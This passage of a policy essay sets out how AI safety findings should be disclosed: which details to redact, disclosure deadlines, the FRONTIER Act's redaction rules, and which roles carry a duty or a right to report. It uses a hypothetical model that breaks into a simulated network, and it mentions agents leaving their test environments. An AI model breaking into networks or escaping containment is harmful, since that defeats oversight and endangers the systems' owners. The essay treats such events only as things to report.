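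A right to make a safety finding public need not cover every detail. There are good reasons to withhold some details, but they seldom justify withholding the finding itself.

| Detail | Why withhold it | What could still appear | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for an attack or weapon | Readers could follow them | The ability, the test conditions and the success rate | Perhaps never |
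| An unpatched flaw in someone's system | Attackers could use it before the owner fixes it | That a flaw exists and the owner knows | When the owner fixes it |
| Trade secrets | Rivals could copy the method | The result, without the training method | When the method becomes known |
| Personal data | Exposure could harm people named in a log | The log without the names | Often never, but removing names costs little |
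| Classified information | Disclosure may be a crime | Whatever the government clears | When the government declassifies it |

The researcher could write that Larkfield's model broke into a simulated company network without help in four of ten attempts, although Larkfield states in its risk report that the model can't do this. Readers couldn't learn how to attack a network from that sentence, as they might from the full log.

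Announcing a safety finding can be risky even without the details. If a model is already public and a simple trick defeats its safeguards, announcing that it can help make a weapon invites people to look for the trick. A short delay is sensible then. The case for delay is much weaker for an unreleased model, because outsiders can't use it yet.

### Fixed deadlines in software security

Software researchers have long used such delays. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install the fix. The CERT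 Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists.

The deadline matters because the maker can ask for more time but can't stop publication. An AI developer that controls what an evaluator publishes can delay a finding for as long as it likes.

Copying this system for AI would take some changes. Project Zero can usually obtain the software it tests without the maker's permission, but an evaluator needs Larkfield's permission to see an unreleased model. The deadline would therefore have to be in a law or in the evaluator's contract. There is also no obvious equivalent of a patch for a dangerous ability. Larkfield might add a filter that blocks most requests for network attacks, and Larkfield and the evaluator could argue for months about whether that fixed the problem.

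A 90-day period would also end long after Larkfield's release. A better rule would require a summary of any unresolved serious finding to be published no later than the model's release. Larkfield could gain time by postponing the release, which a cautious developer would want to do anyway. Findings about models that a developer uses only internally would need a fixed number of days, since those models may never be released.

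### Redactions under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has no such deadline for individual findings. It requires developers to publish certain reports but lets them redact parts. In the annual audit report and the report on a new model, they may do so to protect their trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The grounds for redacting the public version of an IVO's assessment are similar and also include privacy, but those redactions may go only as far as is "reasonably necessary". The bill sets no such limit for the other reports.

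"Risk-prevention mechanisms" is a worryingly broad ground. An IVO's most important criticism will often be that a safeguard doesn't work, and Larkfield could argue, sometimes correctly, that publishing the criticism would reveal how the safeguard works.

The public version must describe what kind of material is missing and justify its removal. The developer must also keep, for at least five years, any information redacted from its own publications and the annual audit report. These rules are useful because they make it hard to hide that something is missing.

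The bill provides less help to anyone who doubts a justification. The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can ask for a review of a redaction in an IVO's assessment, and the Under Secretary must decide within 30 days. A journalist can't ask for a review, and neither can the IVO, even though it wrote the report and knows exactly what Larkfield removed. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the redaction was improper, but a developer that left it in place would probably break the publication rule and risk the bill's daily fines. The bill has no review procedure for redactions in the other reports.

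Freedom-of-information requests wouldn't help either, because the bill exempts IVOs' reports. That exemption doesn't cover incident reports, which are in a different part of the bill. But the Under Secretary must limit access to incident reports to staff who need the information, and ordinary exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, could still apply.

### Could the public tell that a serious finding was missing?

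If the finding was in an IVO's regular assessment, a careful reader would at least see a gap and a reason for it, but other findings might be withheld without any visible sign. For example, nobody has to publish an IVO's supplemental reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce must publish final orders against a model but need not publish provisional ones. The Secretary could therefore suspend Larkfield's model under a provisional order and let the order lapse without telling the public, although committees in Congress would hear about it within three days. A developer may also postpone its public report on a model if, for reasons of security or national security, it releases the model to selected customers under confidentiality terms.

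Annual statistics would reveal little about a particular danger. From 2028, the Under Secretary would give Congress and the President anonymised totals of the incidents that officials had reviewed. These would exclude unreviewed reports, as well as dangerous abilities that were found in testing but didn't qualify as incidents. California's summaries are similarly limited. Under the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services must omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

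In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which company and product were involved and when the disclosure deadline would expire, with no technical details. A regulator could keep a similar public register of serious AI findings. An entry might read "Larkfield, unreleased model, network attacks, reported 3 November, under review". Congress could also require each IVO to state in its public assessment how many supplemental reports it had filed since its previous assessment, and forbid the developer from redacting the number.

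Some entries in a register would turn out to be false alarms, so each should show whether anyone had confirmed the finding. Entries could also reveal which employee reported a finding. If only three people at Larkfield had seen the network result, an entry dated the day after a tense meeting might be enough to identify the researcher. The regulator could publish findings from employees in quarterly batches without exact dates, and withhold any that would still identify their source.

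## Which roles should have a duty to disclose, and which a right?

A public register can list only the findings that somebody reports. An evaluator, a researcher and a contractor all know something about Larkfield's network result, and each could reasonably hope that one of the others will report it. Legislators can let all of them choose whether to report, require all of them to report, or require some to report and protect the rest if they choose to.

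### Six tests for assigning a duty

Whether a role should carry a duty depends on the answers to six questions:

- Does the role let a person see the evidence itself, with enough context to interpret it?
- Is the person competent to judge how serious it is?
- Can the person stop the release or fix the problem?
- Has the person vouched for a public claim that the evidence contradicts?
- What would reporting cost the person?
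- Would a duty make other people less candid with the person, or produce many false alarms?

A duty to disclose makes little sense without access and competence, because people can't report what they haven't seen, and it would be unfair to fine them for misreading a log they don't know how to read. A duty is fair when someone has authority over a release or responsibility for a claim. Someone who can stop a dangerous release and does nothing has contributed to it, and someone who has told the public that a model is safe should correct the statement if it turns out to be wrong. The risk to the person reporting counts against a duty. Legislators can reduce that risk by banning retaliation, but they have less control over how candid people are.

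The same person can have a duty to disclose a finding to one recipient and only a right to disclose it to another. It's reasonable to require a tester to record a bad result and tell her manager, which is already most of her job, without requiring her to report it to the government.

A duty also needs a narrower trigger than a right, because a person who misjudges when the duty applies can face a penalty. The federal whistleblower bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a single government-led effort to build advanced AI, warns that such a danger may be hard to prove because experts disagree so much about the risks. It mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Sayidali and colleagues worry less about the existing wording,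 because courts haven't required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up.

Either wording could work for a right, but both are too vague to trigger a duty. Under the looser one, a prosecutor could accuse almost any safety researcher of staying silent about something. It would be better to list events that two people could agree had happened, such as a model doing something its developer has told the government or the public it can't do, or an agent leaving its test environment. Because no list will be complete, people who are competent to judge should also have to report serious harm that they reasonably believe is imminent.

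### Who should have the duty?

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act put the duty to report incidents on the developer alone. This has advantages: the developer holds nearly all the evidence, the government knows whom to fine, and no individual has to risk their career to avoid a fine.

The approach fails when a developer reads the rule narrowly. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Medicare breach. The institute thinks legal uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason. Clearer rules would help, but nobody else would have a duty to disclose if a developer chose not to.

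Others would add a duty for outside auditors and give employees a protected right. Representative Jay Obernolte supports both. He introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require IVOs to report, and he cosponsors the whistleblower bill. Legal 500 quotes him as wanting people who identify threats to be able to "speak up without fear of retaliation". Anthropic's position is similar. Its draft bill would require evaluators to report imminent risks. In its June framework, Anthropic proposed banning both retaliation against people who report in good faith and contracts that restrict such reports, but it didn't propose requiring employees to report.

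Sayidali and colleagues argue that employees should have this right because many serious AI risks aren't yet illegal. Congress has had more than one proposal to create it. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed an amendment that would add nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, and a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act has its own version.

A stricter approach would also require named executives and safety staff to disclose findings. American nuclear law does this for executives, but the main AI proposals do not. Anthropic's framework would require each developer to name the officer primarily accountable for its safety framework and certify every year that it had complied. Under the FRONTIER Act, the annual auditor would assess whether the developer had designated and empowered senior staff to carry out its framework. Both proposals would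 help a regulator identify which executive to question, but neither would penalise that executive personally for staying silent.

The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2025) makes the fullest case for placing binding duties on technical staff. She would require AI engineers to hold a licence before building commercial products. Professional bodies would write the standards, tribunals would investigate complaints from peers and the public, and engineers who fell short could lose their livelihoods. Sharma expects this to help engineers refuse dangerous orders and discuss risks with professionals at other companies. Such standards could include a duty to report danger. An article in Lawfare makes the same case more briefly and also proposes academic requirements at accredited universities.

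The history of licensing software engineers is discouraging. Texas introduced licences in 1998, and practitioners disliked them. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, called licensing "premature" and doubted that it would make software more reliable, according to *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022). In *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier saw the appeal of the idea but wasn't sure it was feasible.

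Another legal scholar, Bryan Choi, doubts that AI engineering has enough agreed standards to hold engineers to a professional standard of care. Sharma replies that a field without standards most needs a profession to develop them. That may be right in the long run, but a tribunal judging Larkfield's researcher today would have no standard for deciding whether four successes in ten attempts are alarming.

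Few writers on AI seem to defend requiring everyone who knows of a safety finding to disclose it. Even Sharma's proposal would cover engineers but not a billing clerk. A universal duty would have the advantage that a company couldn't avoid it by keeping bad news from people with the relevant job titles. But most of a developer's staff can't judge a test result, and the child abuse records suggest that compulsory reports from nonprofessionals are less reliable than voluntary ones.

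### How a duty can protect people or turn them into scapegoats

If the law required Larkfield's researcher to report, she could tell angry colleagues that she had no choice, and her manager would have less reason to ask her to keep quiet. This defence works better when the duty has a clear trigger. If she must report any agent that leaves its test environment, everyone can see that she had no discretion. But a duty to report any "serious danger" would let her manager say that nobody else thought the danger was serious, and she would have to defend her own judgement.

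A duty can also make a junior employee the scapegoat. Suppose Larkfield releases the model, someone uses it to attack a hospital, and investigators find the researcher's old test result. The executives could truthfully say that she had a legal duty to report it and didn't. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) supports licences for people who develop high-risk AI, but criticises codes of ethics that focus on individuals rather than the collective failures of their employers. The same criticism applies to disclosure duties.

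Legislators could avoid most of this problem by letting junior staff fulfil their duty with a written report to a named superior, much as American securities lawyers can. The duty would then pass to the superior, and the dated report would prove it. Junior staff would still keep much of the protection a duty gives, because a researcher who must log every dangerous result isn't accusing anyone when she logs one.

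Someone with a right to disclose may also stay silent. Suppose five members of Larkfield's safety staff have seen the result and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one will report it. But they have the same managers, own shares in the same company, and have all heard what happened to the last person who complained. If these influences are so strong that all five would make the same choice, the chance is only 30%. Giving staff a right is therefore much safer when somebody outside the company has a duty to disclose.

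Compelled reports can also incriminate the people who make them. Larkfield's head of safety might have to admit that he signed a false statement, and an engineer whose mistake let an agent onto the internet would have to describe the mistake. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves in criminal cases. American courts have still upheld some reporting duties, but someone who faced a penalty for not reporting their own crime would probably challenge the penalty. A sensible law would stop prosecutors and employers from using a prompt, truthful report against the person who made it. They could still rely on other evidence, so the head of safety could be punished for a deliberate lie even if he reported it.

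A researcher who had a duty to disclose but no protection from retaliation would be punished whether she reported or stayed silent. She might still not report, since few realistic fines would outweigh the equity she could lose. Congress would create this situation if it added a staff duty to the FRONTIER Act without also passing a ban on retaliation.

### The audit organisation, its lead auditor and its junior staff

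An organisation that audits a developer should have a duty to report. It sees confidential evidence, employs experts, and tells outsiders how far they can trust the developer. Its staff don't depend on the developer for equity or visas. The main argument for giving it only a right to report is that developers would tell it less if it had a duty. That is a serious drawback, but if the auditor were free to keep quiet, outsiders could learn little from its silence.

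The audit organisation should report to the regulator in confidence within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief, without waiting until it is certain. It needs immunity for reports made in good faith, and protection from gag clauses and early termination.

The lead auditor signs the conclusion, which is a good reason to give them a personal duty to disclose. In a large organisation everyone may claim that someone else decided not to report, but a signatory can't plausibly claim not to know what the report contains. The FRONTIER Act would make an IVO's lead partner certify that the report was accurate and that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest. The argument for a right instead is that personal penalties could drive people out of a field already short of experts, or push them to report everything. Penalising people only for knowingly staying silent,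 and not for honest mistakes, would meet most of this objection. If the audit organisation refuses to report a finding, the lead auditor should have to tell the regulator directly, and should be protected from retaliation by both the organisation and the developer.

A junior tester should have a duty to report findings in writing to the lead auditor, and a protected right, but no duty, to contact the regulator. The tester may have watched a model break into a network without having read the contract or the developer's risk report. The best argument for a duty to contact the regulator is that the lead auditor might hide the result to keep a client. But a protected right also lets the tester bypass a dishonest lead auditor, and it doesn't penalise a tester who wrongly trusted one who seemed honest.

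The developer could probably work out which junior tester had objected, because the FRONTIER Act requires the annual audit report to list everyone involved. The ban on retaliation should therefore cover the developer as well as the tester's own employer.

### Embedded evaluators

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, to be experts in testing the most capable models, and to hold no equity in the company they examine. The case for a duty to disclose is strongest for people who meet these conditions, because they can judge a finding about as well as the developer's safety staff can and have much less to lose by reporting it.

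Candour is again the argument for giving embedded evaluators a right to disclose rather than a duty. They learn a lot from conversations with staff, who would say less if evaluators had to report every worrying remark to a regulator.

For now, the duty should therefore cover only imminent serious harm and test results that contradict a safety claim the developer has made to the government or the public. Both should be acceptable to an honest developer, which can avoid most reports about contradictions by correcting its claims. Evaluators should have a right to report any other serious danger, whatever their contracts say. The same rules would suit evaluators who test a model from outside under a voluntary contract. If a law made access compulsory, developers couldn't exclude evaluators to avoid a broader duty, so the duty could be as broad as an audit organisation's.

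All evaluators should report to the regulator and need the same immunity and contract protections as auditors.

### Internal auditors

Internal auditors check how a company manages its risks, and they report directly to the board instead of to the managers whose work they review. They are standard in listed companies and banks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how AI developers could use them. An internal auditor could check whether a model's tests are valid, whether its security and monitoring work, or whether the company's procedures would stop an unsafe release. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks currently cover developers' governance or compliance with their own safety frameworks.

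A company can staff its internal audit with employees, an outside firm, or an internal head of audit working with outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the last option because employees can look at the most sensitive material and outsiders add expertise and credibility. Fully internal teams carry less risk of leaks but raise more doubts about independence.

The case for giving internal auditors a duty to report to the government is that they may see more of the company than anyone else below the board, and aren't responsible for getting the model released. The case for giving them only a right is that colleagues would treat them as government informants if they had a duty, and most internal auditors depend on the company for pay. They should have a duty to report serious findings to the board and to the outside auditor, who has a duty to report to the regulator. The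 finding then leaves the company without the internal auditor having to decide whether it meets the legal threshold. Internal auditors also need a right to contact the regulator themselves, and the company shouldn't be able to dismiss the head of audit without giving the regulator its reasons.

This works only if internal auditors are quick enough. Gomez and colleagues cite a gap of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so an auditor working on an annual cycle could find a problem three releases too late.

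### The executive who signs risk reports

Larkfield's head of safety signed the claim that the new evidence contradicts, and he can probably delay the release. Both are strong reasons to give him a duty to disclose. The best argument for giving him only a right is that an executive who risks a personal fine may avoid learning about problems or fill every risk report with vague caveats. A law could reduce the first danger by requiring the company to show him every serious test result before he signs. Vague caveats are harder to prevent, although an outside auditor can criticise them.

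Once the executive learns of evidence that contradicts a signed claim, he should have 72 hours to notify the regulator and either correct the claim or explain in writing why it still stands. If the developer has published the claim, it should publish the correction too. The executive needs protection from dismissal for complying, and the limit on using his report against him should apply. Resigning shouldn't cancel the duty, or an executive could avoid it by leaving the day he learned of the evidence.

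A company could also appoint a head of safety who has no power, to take the blame. To prevent this, the law should require a signature from the person with the power to stop the release. At many developers, that would be the chief executive.

### Safety staff

There is a fairly good case for extending the duty to disclose to safety staff. They usually see a finding first and understand it best, and there are few enough of them that their reports wouldn't overwhelm a regulator.

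The case for giving safety staff a right to disclose, rather than a duty, rests mainly on two arguments. First, a duty could force them to risk their jobs, when they may have millions of dollars in equity and some would have to leave the country if they were fired. Second, they need to try odd experiments and discuss half-formed worries with each other, and fewer would mention a worry if their colleagues had to report it to the government.

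It would be better to give employees a duty to disclose findings inside the company and a right to disclose them outside it. They should log any serious result within 24 hours and send it to the responsible executive and the internal auditor. They should also have to answer an outside auditor's questions about a result truthfully. Answering questions is much less demanding than volunteering information to the government, but an auditor who asks good ones would learn much of what a wider duty would reveal. Employees should be free to go to the regulator at any time, with protection for their jobs, equity and immigration status.

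### Other staff, contractors and former employees

A right to report suits Larkfield's billing employee better than a duty, because she can't judge the network result and has no control over the release. The best argument for giving staff outside risk roles a duty is that she might be the only person willing to report the result. Bommasani and colleagues point out that most whistleblower protections cover all employees, so SB 53 is unusual in protecting only risk staff when they report catastrophic danger. Staff outside risk roles should be able to use the company's channel or go straight to the regulator.

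Most contractors, including the one who read a single strange transcript, need only access to confidential expert advice, protection from losing their contracts, and the right to disclose. But a contractor whose job is to test models for danger should have the same duty as safety staff to log results, because otherwise a developer could avoid the duty by outsourcing the testing.

Federal law protects employees of federal contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", including to members of Congress, according to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors*. If Larkfield sells its model to a federal agency, its billing employee may already have a stronger right to disclose than SB 53 gives her.

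President Trump signed the executive order named in that title on 20 November 2026. It requires federal contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests about their work with the executive branch. It doesn't change employees' rights, although a manager who misunderstood it might try to stop someone from talking to Congress.

Former employees should have a right to contact the regulator, but not a duty. Although the developer can no longer dismiss them, they can't check what they remember or find out whether the company has since fixed the problem. They should be protected from losing their vested equity and from agreements that forbid criticism. Executives and lead auditors who leave, however, should keep their duties concerning claims they signed.

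### Independent researchers without a contract

The best argument for giving independent researchers a duty to disclose is that they sometimes find what others have missed or kept quiet about, as the Nightingale Collective did with the posts on the German wiki. But they have no confidential access, have promised nobody anything, and may work unpaid in their spare time. A duty would give them a reason to stop looking, and a government that forced private citizens to report their research would raise concerns about free speech.

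Researchers with no connection to the developer should be free to decide whether to disclose what they find. It would usually be sensible for them to tell the developer and any victim first, and then publish, leaving out details that would help an attacker. They need protection from lawsuits and account bans when they test public models in good faith, and a regulator that accepts their reports.

### What would happen at Larkfield

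If these rules had been in force when Larkfield's researcher first saw the model break into the simulated network, she would have logged the result within a day. Larkfield would then have had to show it to the head of safety before he signed the risk report. He would probably have changed the claim, and the evaluator's later result would have surprised nobody.

Now suppose she mentioned it to a colleague but never logged it. The evaluator gets its result nine days before the release, and the researcher hears about it that day.

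| Days before release | Who acts | What they do | Recipient | Duty or right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Evaluator | Saves the logs and shares the result | Head of safety | Duty |
| 8 | Researcher | Logs her earlier result | Head of safety and internal auditor | Duty, a month late |
| 9 to 0 | Researcher | Describes what she saw and which log to request | Regulator | Right |
| 9 to 0 | Contractor | Passes on what he remembers of the transcript | Regulator or an expert adviser | Right |
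| 6 | Evaluator | Reports that the result contradicts the risk report | Regulator | Duty |
| 6 | Head of safety | Corrects the claim or defends it in writing | Regulator, and the public if he corrects it | Duty |
| 5 | Internal auditor | Explains why nobody logged the first result | Board and outside auditor | Duty |

The researcher has broken her duty to log the result promptly. Larkfield shouldn't be able to use her late entry to punish her, or she would have a reason to keep hiding the result. Her evidence is valuable because it shows that the evaluator's result wasn't a fluke and that Larkfield had the information before it made the claim.

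The regulator would then have six days to act. If it had the powers in the FRONTIER Act and found an imminent catastrophic risk, it could restrict particular uses of the model instead of stopping the whole release. For example, an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce could allow the model to answer questions but forbid Larkfield to connect it to tools for attacking networks. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. If the danger fell short of an imminent catastrophic risk, Larkfield could release the model, but with a corrected risk report.

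### What if the evaluator and the researcher disagree?

Larkfield claimed that its model couldn't break into a "well-defended" network, so Larkfield and the researcher might well disagree about whether the simulated network was well defended. Suppose the researcher thinks the network's software was outdated. She updates it and runs ten more attempts, and the model succeeds once instead of four times.

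The update may have helped, but these results don't prove it. If the model's true success rate was the same in both tests, five successes in 20 attempts would still split at least this unevenly between them about 30% of the time. Even one success without human help undermines a claim that the model can't do the task.

The evaluator should therefore report on time and attach the researcher's objection. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct an auditor's factual errors without letting them influence its conclusions. Larkfield should get that chance within the 72 hours, and shouldn't be able to extend the deadline by continuing to argue. The regulator could then ask for 100 attempts on the updated network, using the exact version of the model Larkfield plans to release. If the model succeeded in about a quarter of them, the margin of error would be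 roughly nine percentage points either way.

The researcher might instead be convinced that the model is dangerous while the evaluator is unconcerned. The evaluator would still have to report the result because it contradicts Larkfield's claim. If Larkfield had made no claim about network attacks, the evaluator would have no duty to report, but the researcher could still go to the regulator. She may know about tests that the evaluator never saw, so officials shouldn't treat the evaluator's silence as proof that she is wrong.

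The table sets out the duties and rights for each role. Everyone in it should also have a right to report any serious danger to the regulator if they reasonably believe it exists.

| Role | Duty | Recipient and deadline | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit organisation | Report serious danger and false safety claims | Regulator, 72 hours | Immunity, override of confidentiality clauses, no early termination |
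| Lead auditor | Make sure the organisation reports, or report personally | Regulator, 72 hours | No penalty for honest mistakes, no retaliation by employer or developer |
| Auditor's junior staff | Pass on serious results in writing | Lead auditor, 24 hours | No retaliation by employer or developer |
| Embedded evaluator | Report imminent harm and results that contradict safety claims | Regulator, 72 hours | The same as an audit organisation |
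| Internal auditor | Report serious findings | Board and outside auditor, promptly | Dismissal only with reasons given to the regulator |
| Executive who signs risk reports | Correct or defend a claim that new evidence contradicts | Regulator, 72 hours; public if the claim was public | Limits on using the report against the executive, no retaliation |
| Safety staff | Log serious results and answer auditors truthfully | Executive and internal auditor, 24 hours | Job, equity and immigration status |
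| Other staff | None | Regulator or company channel, if they choose | The same as safety staff |
| Contractor | None, unless hired to test for danger | Regulator or expert adviser, if they choose | No loss of contract, cover equal to employees' |
| Former employee | None, except for claims they signed | Regulator, if they choose | Vested equity, no enforcement of gag clauses |
| Independent researcher | None | Developer, any victim, regulator or public, if they choose | No lawsuits or account bans for good-faith testing |
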